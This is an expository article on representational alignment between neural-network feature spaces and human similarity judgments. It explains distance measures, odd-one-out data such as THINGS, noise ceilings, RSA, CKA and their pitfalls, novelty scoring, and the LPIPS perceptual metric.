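# Representational alignment between learned feature spaces and human similarity judgments

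## What does it mean for a network's features to match human judgments of similarity?

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same items as similar or dissimilar. In machine-learning research, one system is usually an artificial neural network, which learns from examples to turn inputs such as photographs or sentences into lists of numbers, and the other is a group of people. Suppose people find a photograph of a cat more like a photograph of a dog than like one of a candelabra. The network matches that judgment if its numbers for the cat are closer to its numbers for the dog than to those for the candelabra. High alignment means that the network matches most such judgments.

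Psychologists worked on this idea decades before researchers applied it to neural networks. In the 1960s Roger Shepard developed multidimensional scaling, which takes people's similarity judgments and places the items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a related method to compare how monkey and human brains respond to the same pictures. In the following decade researchers began comparing image-recognition networks with human brains in a similar way. The subject has also been called concept alignment, system alignment and latent space alignment, among other names. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than thirty researchers from psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, proposes a common vocabulary for it.

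### Embeddings and the distances between them

A list of numbers can describe a thing well. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues found that the emotional meaning of words varies mainly along three scales: how pleasant the word is, how intense an emotion it provokes, and how much control it suggests. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on language technology (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), scores "courageous" at 8.0, 5.5 and 7.4 on these scales, "music" at 7.7, 5.6 and 6.5, and "heartbreak" at 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. If the three numbers are treated as coordinates, each word is a point in a three-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a list a vector.

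Once items are points, the distance between them can stand in for dissimilarity. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. Subtract one list from the other number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2 + (a_2-b_2)^2 + \dots + (a_n-b_n)^2}$$

"Courageous" and "music" come out about 0.95 apart, "courageous" and "heartbreak" about 6.69 apart.

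A trained network produces the same sort of list, only longer. An image passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Researchers take the numbers from a late layer, often the second-to-last, and call that list the image's embedding. The network's feature space is the space that contains all the embeddings. Osgood's scales had names, but training determines what each number in an embedding represents, and most of the axes have no obvious meaning. Distances between embeddings can still be meaningful. Jurafsky and Martin show a space in which a program has learned 200 numbers per word from running text, and the nearest neighbours of "sweet" include "honey", "candy", "juice" and "chocolate".

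Another of their examples shows a weakness of Euclidean distance. They count how often certain words appear near "computer" and near "data" in Wikipedia. The two counts are 1,670 and 1,683 for "digital", 3,325 and 3,982 for "information", and 2 and 8 for "cherry". The Euclidean distance from "digital" to "information" is about 2,833, while the distance from "digital" to "cherry" is only about 2,364. This puts "digital" closer to "cherry", even though its meaning is closer to that of "information". It happens because the counts for "information" are roughly twice as large as those for "digital", although their proportions are nearly the same.

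Cosine similarity removes the effect of size. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, seen as arrows from the origin:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of the arrow. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. On the same counts, "digital" has a cosine of 0.996 with "information" and 0.86 with "cherry", which restores the sensible order. The points are the same, so only the change of formula changed which word was nearer to "digital". Jurafsky and Martin call cosine the standard way to compute similarity from embeddings, and much of the work on images uses it too.

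### Agreement about relations, and agreement about goals

A network's features match human judgments of similarity to the extent that both agree on which images are relatively alike. The comparison relies on these relations because a network's individual numbers don't correspond one-to-one with parts of a person's mental representation. A network might use 768 numbers per image, for example, while a brain scan records thousands of small volumes of tissue, and no number corresponds to any particular volume. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares networks with brain scans, electrode recordings and similarity judgments in the usual way, by building a table of dissimilarities between every pair of images for each system and then testing how well the tables agree.

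Representational alignment is different from alignment in discussions of AI safety, which usually means that a system pursues what people want it to pursue. A burglar and a locksmith may agree perfectly about which locks are alike but have different goals. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, illustrate the distinction with a meeting between a sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist. The two handle the same materials but categorize them so differently that the alchemist would learn little from watching the chemist's experiment, and they would struggle to explain their values to each other. On this view, a shared representation is a precursor to expressing common values.

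However, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) write in the preprint of the survey that representational alignment is neither a prerequisite for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them. Two sorting programs can return the same list through quite different internal steps, and two systems with similar early processing can diverge later on. They still think the link between representation and behaviour is close enough to be useful, because what a system represents at the start constrains what it will learn to do.

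The survey divides the field's work by aim into measuring, bridging and increasing alignment. Measuring means finding out how similar two systems' representational structures are, usually by giving both the same items, without changing either system. Neuroscientists compare monkeys with people this way, and cognitive scientists compare speakers of different languages. Bridging means bringing two representations into one shared space so that items from either can be compared directly. Brain researchers do this to pool scans from several people, and engineers do it when they project pictures and captions into a joint space. Increasing alignment means changing at least one system to make it more like the other, for instance by training a network on human similarity judgments or training a small network to imitate a large one. Sucholutsky and colleagues note that these categories overlap, since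 comparing two tables of dissimilarities already puts both systems into a common form, which is a kind of bridging. The reasons for increasing alignment also vary, as a psychologist may want a better model of the mind while an engineer wants better performance on a later task.

### Four ways of asking people

The human half of the comparison comes from experiments, and the design of the experiment affects what "similar" ends up meaning.

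In one design, a person sees a reference picture and two others and picks whichever of the two is closer to the reference. Sucholutsky and Griffiths base their definition of alignment on how often two systems give the same answer to questions of this form, "is a closer to b than to c?" An experimenter can get more answers from each trial by asking people to rank several items by similarity to a single reference. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) points out that a ranking of $m$ items supplies $m(m-1)/2$ answers, or 28 for eight pictures, provided that the other items on the screen do not influence each judgment. Builders of perceptual metrics such as LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, often use distorted copies of the reference as the alternatives, so people judge visible damage more than meaning.

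In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items, with none serving as a reference, and picks the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy triplet (cat, dog, candelabra) and an ambiguous one (knife, table, candelabra). Each choice settles two comparisons. Picking the candelabra from the first triplet means that the cat and the dog are each closer to the other than to the candelabra, but it doesn't show which animal the candelabra resembles more. The largest collection used in the paper, by Martin Hebart and colleagues, holds 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers about pictures from 1,854 object categories. That many categories allow about 1.06 billion triplets, so the answers cover about 0.14% of them. Odd-one-out answers therefore do not directly yield a table of similarities, as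 *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes, and researchers have to fit a model to fill in the rest.

Rating scales do yield a table directly, since the average rating for each pair goes into its cell. Joshua Peterson and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of images from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"), as *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes. Words can be rated on the same scale. In a set that Jurafsky and Martin quote, "vanish" and "disappear" score 9.8, "muscle" and "bone" 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of images, so 120 images make 7,140 pairs. People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 6 is another's 8, and the method assumes that they can put a number on likeness at all. Muttenthaler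 and colleagues count both as reasons to prefer triplets.

The fourth method is to have people drag pictures around a computer screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they are. This is quick, because a single arrangement of ten pictures gives 45 distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues use two such collections, with 20 participants each: one covers 118 photographs, and the other has sets of 144, three for each of 48 kinds of object. A flat screen cannot show four pictures at equal distances from one another, even if a person finds them all equally dissimilar. Participants in these studies were also told to group the pictures by meaning, which meant setting aside similarities such as a shared colour.

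The best method depends on what one wants to know. *VICE* (2022), a paper on inferring mental dimensions from odd-one-out answers, argues for that task by speculating that a reference item may steer people towards certain features, whereas three items on an equal footing force them to weigh all three pairs. This seems reasonable.

### From similarity to novelty

With distances in hand, it is easy to put a number on how unfamiliar something is. Collect examples that count as familiar (the reference set), embed them, embed the new item, and measure how far the new item lies from its nearest familiar neighbours. That distance is the novelty score, or anomaly score. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, write it as

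$$d(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{f \in N_k(f_y)} \lVert f - f_y\rVert^2$$

where $f_y$ is the embedding of the new item $y$ and $N_k(f_y)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest familiar embeddings. An item whose score exceeds a chosen threshold counts as anomalous. The standard version in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) averages the plain distances without squaring them. With one neighbour this makes no difference to which item ranks as the more novel; with several it can.

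The scaling of features can change which new items are closest to familiar ones. In a small example, two numbers describe each item's shape and colour, and the familiar items are (0,0) and (1,0), which differ only slightly in shape. A new item X at (0,3) has the same shape as the first familiar item but a very different colour, while a new item Y at (2,0) has a familiar colour and a somewhat new shape. If each new item's score is its distance to the nearest familiar item, X scores 3 and Y scores 1. Multiplying the colour axis by 0.2, so that colour matters only a fifth as much, lowers X's score to 0.6 and leaves Y's at 1, so X is now closer than Y.

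| | Novelty of X | Novelty of Y | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour at full weight | 3 | 1 | X |
| Colour multiplied by 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | Y |

If colour has weight $w$, X scores $3w$ while Y still scores 1, so their order flips at $w = 1/3$. What counts as strange therefore depends on the features and their weights, even when the items and the reference set stay the same.

Bergman and colleagues found the same dependence in practice. Nearest-neighbour scoring did not perform well on raw pixels, but it beat the specialised methods of 2020 when applied to the features of a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. In one test, they treated one of ten classes of small images as normal and the rest as anomalies, and scored each method by the chance that it ranks an anomaly above a normal image. Their method averaged 92.5%, compared with 90.1% for the best rival. *Quantifying Statistical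 Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) also applies nearest-neighbour scoring to both the original data and a pretrained network's features.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in 1977, because human similarity judgments depend on context and, unlike distances, are not symmetric. But Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distance can fit human judgments very well if the weights on the dimensions can change with the context.

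Human similarity judgments carry information about those weights. Suppose we show someone the familiar item (0,0) and ask whether (1,0) or X is more like it. If they choose X, then $3w$ must be less than 1 for that person, which is exactly when Y is more novel than X. A network whose weights fit this answer would also rank Y as more novel.

If a network's features matched human similarity judgments, would its novelty scores generally match what people find strange? The answer matters to AI safety because one proposal is to have an AI system keep to situations that resemble familiar ones. That protects people only if the situations they would find strange are also far from familiar ones by the system's measure of distance.

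A yes is harder to justify than the small example suggests. X's nearest familiar item is (0,0) and Y's is (1,0), so comparing their distances means comparing two pairs with no item in common, which no single odd-one-out or reference question does. The example worked because the two familiar items happen to be exactly as far apart as Y is from (1,0). The score also depends on which examples are in the reference set, while a person's sense of the familiar comes from a lifetime of examples. It is also not obvious that people judge strangeness by distance to the nearest familiar case.

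## How is the match between a network and people measured?

Researchers have two main ways to measure how well a network's features match human judgments of similarity. They can ask the network and people the same odd-one-out questions and count how often the answers agree. Or they can make one table of the similarities between all pairs of items for the network and another for people, and compare the two tables.

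### The THINGS data

Much of this work uses THINGS, the collection of photographs behind the 1.46 million odd-one-out answers described earlier. Its makers sampled the 1,854 kinds of object from concrete nouns that a picture can show, such as "dog" and "spaghetti", and sorted them into 27 broad categories, according to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* contains the full set of 4.70 million answers. They come from 12,340 people paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports an average age of about 37 among those who gave their age. The 4.70 million answers cover only about 0.44% of the possible triplets.

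A network can be tested on these questions without further training. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* embeds the three images and computes the cosine similarity of each pair. The image left out of the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets where the person picked the same image. Random guessing gives 33.3%.

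Each triplet contains three randomly chosen images, so most triplets mix very different things. People's answers therefore mainly reflect broad categories, as the same paper notes. A network could score well by separating animals from tools and food, even if it arranged dog breeds quite differently from the way people do.

### The noise ceiling

No network can reach 100%, because people disagree about many triplets. Suppose 60% of people pick the candelabra from a triplet, 30% the table and 10% the knife. The best prediction is "candelabra", and it is wrong for 40% of people. The noise ceiling is the share of people who give the most popular answer, averaged over all triplets. The usual figure for the THINGS triplets is about 66.67%.

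One simple mixture would produce exactly this number. If everyone agreed on half of the triplets and everyone guessed on the other half, the ceiling would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The real triplets presumably range from obvious to hopeless, with many in between. In any case, a network that scores 50% is halfway from chance to the ceiling, so its score is better than it looks.

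The ceiling is also usually higher than the score of a typical person. In the candelabra example, two people chosen at random give the same answer 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46), while a network that always gives the most common answer matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time.

To estimate a ceiling, researchers have to give the same triplets to many people, because too few answers per triplet make the ceiling look higher than it is. If only three people answered each triplet and all of them guessed, the most popular answer would still have an average share of 17/27, or 63%, although the true ceiling would be 33%.

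For other kinds of data, a common way to estimate the ceiling is to split the data into random halves, compute a similarity table from each and check how well the two agree. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compare speech models with the measured acoustics of vowels, and their halves agree almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.997. They point out that this shows only that the measurement is stable. An error that the measuring software makes consistently appears in both halves and does not change the ceiling. The same would be true of similarity judgments if, say, everyone misread the instructions in the same way.

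### From similarities to choices

Accuracy uses only the order of the three similarities. To predict how often people will choose each answer, researchers need a rule that also uses their sizes. For a triplet of images $i$, $j$ and $k$, the rule in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* gives the probability that a person finds the pair $a,b$ the most similar:

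$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Here $S_{ab}$ is the similarity between $a$ and $b$. The formula is a softmax, a standard way to turn any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose the similarities are 2 for cat and dog, 1 for dog and candelabra, and 0 for cat and candelabra. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The rule divides each exponential by this total, so it predicts that about 67% of people pick the candelabra as the odd one out, 24% the cat and 9% the dog. If people answered this way, a network with exactly the right similarities would still match only 67% of their answers to this triplet.

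Adding the same number to all three similarities changes nothing, because only the gaps matter. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, although accuracy stays the same. Cosines are a poor fit for the rule as it stands. They lie between −1 and 1, so the top probability could never exceed about 0.79, even for a triplet on which everyone agrees. When the researchers train on human answers, they use inner products, which have no such limit. (The inner product of two vectors is the top line of the cosine formula, without the division by their lengths.)

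### Representational similarity analysis

Comparing whole tables of similarities requires a table of human similarities. Researchers can build one from odd-one-out answers by taking all the trials in which two objects appeared together and computing the share in which people chose the third object as the odd one out. *From photos to sketches* and *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* both calculate similarity this way. The second paper also gives the network the odd-one-out task, so that people and the network produce the same kind of data. THINGS has about 1.7 million pairs of objects, so each pair appears in only about eight of the 4.70 million trials on average. A share computed from about eight trials is a rough estimate, which is another reason to fit a model to the answers.

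Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network and people on the same $N$ items. For each, the researcher computes the distance between every pair of items and writes it in an $N \times N$ table. The distance from cat to dog is the same as the distance from dog to cat, so only the $N(N-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal are needed. The RSA score is the correlation between these entries in the two tables.

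Most studies use Spearman's correlation, which replaces the distances with their ranks. This is useful because a human rating scale and a network's distances have different units, and nobody expects one to be a fixed multiple of the other. In this invented example there are four objects and so six pairs, with rank 1 for the most similar pair:

| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | Difference squared |
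|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, pear | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cup, chair | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Apple, cup | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pear, cup | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Apple, chair | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Pear, chair | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With $m$ pairs and rank differences $d$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.89$$

That is a high score, yet the model's closest pair is the cup and the chair, while people's is the apple and the pear. Spearman's correlation penalizes a swap between the two closest pairs as much as a swap between the two most distant ones. With many objects, most pairs are distant. If the 27 THINGS categories were all the same size, fewer than 4% of pairs would lie within one category. An RSA score over all pairs therefore mostly measures global structure, or how the broad categories are arranged. A novelty score that uses nearest neighbours depends on the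 few percent of pairs within categories.

Khaous and Wisniewski point out that RSA also leaves open which distance and which type of correlation to use. Switching from Euclidean distance to cosine can change which items are neighbours, as the word counts for "digital" and "cherry" showed earlier.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables, but fills them with inner products instead of distances. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it for comparing networks. They argued that some older measures could not give meaningful answers when features have more dimensions than there are items, which is common.

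To compute the simplest version, linear CKA, one first subtracts from each feature its average over all items. The inner products between all pairs of items then form one table for each system, $K$ and $L$. The score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This score is again a cosine similarity, with each table written out as one long list. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a feature space or multiplying all its numbers by the same factor does not change the score, so the two systems can have different axes and units.

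Linear CKA mostly reflects the directions in which the items vary most (the largest principal components). Suppose two networks each represent the items along two directions, with a variance of 10 along one and 1 along the other. If the networks share the large direction but have unrelated small ones, the CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. If they share the small direction but have unrelated large ones, it is 1/101, or about 0.01. CKA weights each shared direction by the product of its variances in the two networks, so a direction with ten times the variance in both has a hundred times the influence.

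In image networks, the directions with the most variance tend to separate broad groups, while finer distinctions account for less of the variance. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* examines the two kinds of structure separately by computing CKA once with only the ten largest components and once without them. In a network whose features had been adjusted to fit human answers while preserving their local structure, the ten largest components resembled those of a network fitted to the answers alone, and the rest still resembled those of the original network.

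Ding and colleagues found in 2021 that removing the smaller components could make features much worse for classification without much effect on CKA, according to *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022). Another version of CKA measures local structure by replacing the inner product with a function that falls quickly towards zero as two items move apart, so that only close neighbours count. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that this version needed about 30,000 images to give stable results, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA. Collections of human similarity judgments usually cover far fewer images.

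### High scores for the wrong reasons

Two systems can have matching tables even though they respond to completely different features of an image. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built such a case in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and measured how far apart the classes were in its features. Then they added a single pixel to each photograph, and its position indicated the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them on the image mirrored the distances between the classes in the network's features.

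A second network, trained on the marked photographs, learned to rely on the pixel. It classified marked photographs perfectly and unmarked ones at about chance. On marked photographs, its RSA score with the first network was still close to the score between two normally trained networks. When the researchers placed the pixels in positions unrelated to the first network's distances, the score was much lower. They repeated the test with recordings from macaque brains, using a small patch instead of the pixel. A network that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

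In natural photographs, shape, colour and texture often vary together. Dogs and cats, for example, are alike in all three respects and differ from ships in each. A system that responds only to shape and one that responds only to texture could therefore produce similar tables of image similarities. For the same reason, the match between two tables can depend on which images are tested. Dujmović and colleagues simulated one system based on straight-line distance and another based on angle, and the two systems' tables agreed closely for birds and bicycles but not for dogs and aeroplanes.

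This is a serious problem for using a high score as evidence about novel inputs. The second network's RSA score with the first was low on photographs without the pixel. Its distances matched only while the coincidence held, and a coincidence is likely to break on novel inputs. Odd-one-out accuracy has the same weakness, since it also tests relations among a fixed set of images.

RSA can also misrepresent what two networks have in common when one kind of feature dominates the distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained many small networks on pairs of tasks and found that RSA scores did not reliably reflect which tasks the networks shared. In a simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), variation unrelated to the task overwhelmed the variation that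 was related to it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically a related result for deep linear networks, a simplified type that researchers can analyse exactly. Two such networks can compute the same function with very different RSA tables, and RSA reliably tracks the shared function only if the way a network solves the task allows just one table.

### Scores that a few points can move

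Davari and colleagues proved that moving part of a set of points far enough in one direction can push linear CKA close to zero, even if the distances within that part stay the same. In one test, they filled two 1,000-dimensional cubes with 10,000 points each and shifted one cube. The CKA between the original and shifted versions quickly dropped below 0.2. They also took a network's features for 10,000 photographs and moved one class in a direction that did not affect how a simple classifier would separate the classes. The CKA fell to nearly zero, while the same classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both versions. Moving the features of a single photograph very far could also lower the score.

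They also changed the CKA scores between a network's layers by training it further, so that a chart of the scores resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. The network's accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. They say these problems may never arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports a similar test on outliers. As 2% of the points were disturbed more strongly, CKA fell to nearly zero, while measures that use only the order of distances were much less affected. This supports using odd-one-out accuracy and RSA with Spearman's correlation, since both use only order.

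CKA can also be too high. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard version approaches 1, even for random, unrelated features, as the number of features grows relative to the number of items. With enough random features, all items are about equally far apart, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and relatively small ones elsewhere. This is a risk with human data, because an experiment might cover 120 images while the network has 768 features or more. A corrected version removes the bias.

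### Whether the choice of measure matters

These faults matter more because different measures often rank networks in different orders. ReSi, a benchmark for similarity measures, tests them on networks of 14 designs and checks whether the measured similarity between two networks predicts how similarly they behave. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports ReSi results for 24 existing measures and describes their performance as very dependent on the task. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that RSA separated families of networks better than the other measures it tested. This favours RSA, but separating families of networks is a different task from identifying which network is closest to people.

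Khaous and Wisniewski suggest that researchers have focused too much on the formula for measuring alignment and too little on the items compared. They studied vowels, which can be mapped by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract without relying on any model. They compared 27 speech representations with this map in 15 languages. RSA, CKA and a third measure all found that trained models matched the map better than simple sound features did, by broadly similar margins relative to each measure's scale. The gap in RSA was 0.0545. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed this gap by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times its size. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed it by only 0.005.

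The order of the models was still fairly stable in the study, but the order of the languages was not. The study doesn't involve human similarity judgments, so its numbers can't be carried over to photographs. But every comparison with people also starts with someone choosing the objects, so a score for 118 photographs depends partly on which photographs were chosen.

### Matching people's ratings but not their similarity structure

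Sometimes a model answers individual questions much as people do but arranges the items differently. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in language models in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*. They wrote or collected 240 sentences of six kinds: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Half were altered versions that had lost the relevant quality, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". More than 200 students and several language models rated sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning.

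The researchers then compared models with people in two ways. For the direct comparison, they averaged the ratings for each kind of sentence and correlated the model's averages with the students' across the 40 questions. For representational similarity analysis (RSA), they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, computed the distances between sentences, and correlated the model's distances with the students'. They made both comparisons with two prompts, one that repeated the students' instructions and one that also asked for a short justification and a number strictly within the range.

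| Model | Direct ratings, first prompt | RSA, first prompt | Direct ratings, second prompt | RSA, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model matched people's ratings better than it matched their similarity structure. The reverse was true for Llama with the first prompt. Larger models did not clearly do better. Among three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, the match in similarity structure improved with size for sarcasm and slang but got worse for emotional sentences.

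The two scores could differ. If a model gave every idiom the students' average ratings for idioms, its direct score on idioms would be perfect. But all its idioms would be at the same point, so its ratings would not show which idioms the students find alike.

However, part of the gap may come from the method. The direct score averages over many sentences, which smooths out errors, while RSA uses distances between individual sentences, where the errors remain. As a partial check, random halves of the students agreed with each other better than the models agreed with the students. The study also builds its similarity tables from the models' ratings rather than their internal features, so it can show that the models' answers relate the sentences to one another differently, but not whether the models represent figurative language differently inside.

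## How do learned perceptual metrics such as LPIPS work?

The simplest measure of how different two images look is pixel distance, the Euclidean distance between their lists of brightness values. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a common measure of image quality, is the same squared error on a logarithmic scale.

Pixel distance is a poor stand-in for human judgment because it compares each pixel separately and ignores the patterns that neighbouring pixels form. For example, a photograph of woven cloth might have pixels that alternate between 120 and 136 on a scale from 0 to 255. Heavy blur turns every pixel into 128, a change of 8 per pixel, so the mean squared difference is 64. Brightening the original by 10 gives a mean squared difference of 100. By this measure, the blurred picture is closer to the original, although its weave has vanished and the brightened picture looks almost unchanged.

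SSIM (the structural similarity index, 2004) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows in the two images. It would detect the blur in the cloth example, because the blurred window has no contrast left. It is less dependable on real photographs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) compared SSIM with distances in the features of a neural network. Pairs that were close by SSIM but far apart in the network's features generally contained some blur. SSIM was also not designed for shifted or warped images.

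### From activations to a distance

Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring distance in a network's features instead, with a metric they named LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It starts from a network already trained for another purpose, usually AlexNet or VGG. Both are early networks trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories.

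LPIPS uses several layers of the network, where most of the comparisons described so far use one embedding from a late layer. The output of each layer is a grid. Every position in the grid corresponds to a region of the image and holds a list of numbers, one per channel, and each channel responds to some pattern, such as a line or a patch of colour. To compare two image patches $x$ and $x_0$, LPIPS runs both through the network and divides the list at each position by its own length. It then subtracts one patch's lists from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a learned weight, and squares and adds the results. Finally it averages over the positions in each layer and adds up the layers:

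$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{p}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{p}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0p}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $l$ runs over the layers, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid in layer $l$, and $p$ runs over the grid's positions. The lists $\hat y^{\,l}_{p}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0p}$ are the normalised activations of the two patches at position $p$. The list $w_l$ has one weight per channel, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the double bars with the raised 2 mean the sum of the squared entries.

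Suppose a layer has only two channels, and at one position the activations are (3, 4) for one patch and (4, 3) for the other. Dividing each list by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the differences become 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.05. With both weights at 1, the total would be 0.08, which is twice the gap between 1 and the cosine of the two lists (0.96). Without learned weights, LPIPS is therefore a cosine distance computed position by position. Activations of (6, 8) would count the same as (3, 4), because dividing by the length keeps only the relative strength of the channels.

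The standard version of LPIPS learns only its weights from human judgments. It has 1,152 weights with AlexNet and 1,472 with VGG. Each training example is a reference patch with two distorted copies. LPIPS computes the distance from the reference to each copy, and a small extra network turns the two distances into a predicted probability that people chose one copy or the other. Training adjusts the weights to fit these predictions to people's choices. The weights cannot go below zero, because a negative weight would make two patches count as more similar the more they differed in that channel. About half of the AlexNet weights ended up at exactly zero, including 79.7% in the first layer and 27.7% in the fifth, so the metric relies mostly on the later layers even though the judgments concern low-level distortions.

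### The 2018 judgments

The human answers come from BAPPS (the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset), which Zhang and colleagues collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk. It contains about 484,000 choices between two altered versions of a reference patch, each made in about three seconds on average. The patches measured only 64 by 64 pixels, which keeps people's attention on low-level differences and away from what the picture shows.

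Some of the alterations were ordinary, such as noise, blur, small shifts and compression, applied alone or in pairs. Others came from 96 small networks that the researchers trained briefly on tasks such as removing noise, to produce the kind of flaws networks leave in images. For a harder test, they also collected judgments on the output of real algorithms that sharpen low-resolution images, fill in missing video frames, remove blur from video or add colour to black-and-white pictures. None of this output was used to train the metrics.

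When people choose between two patches, they can decide for themselves what to pay attention to. A second test avoided this weakness by asking a question with a correct answer. People saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. A good metric should give its smallest distances to the pairs that people confuse. Methods that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores.

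On the choice test, a metric's score on each example is the share of people who made the same choice. If four out of five people pick the left patch, a metric that also picks it scores 80%. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

| Metric | Artificial distortions | Real algorithms | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
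| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, no learned weights | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, learned weights | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, fine-tuned throughout | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| AlexNet, trained from scratch on the judgments | 80.2 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

SSIM did no better than pixel distance overall. A network with random weights was barely better than either, so the network's architecture explains little of LPIPS's success. Training the network to classify photographs accounted for most of the gain, and training it on human judgments then added about one point.

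Zhang and colleagues compute the score for people as $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction who chose one of the patches. Each test triplet has only five answers, so if $p$ comes straight from those five, the formula compares each person with themselves one time in five, and those comparisons always agree. Removing them would lower the average from 73.9% to about 67.4%. By this estimate, which is not in the paper, AlexNet already agreed with a randomly chosen person slightly more often than another person did. This is possible because a metric that always gives the popular answer agrees with people more often than a typical person does, as with the candelabra triplet.

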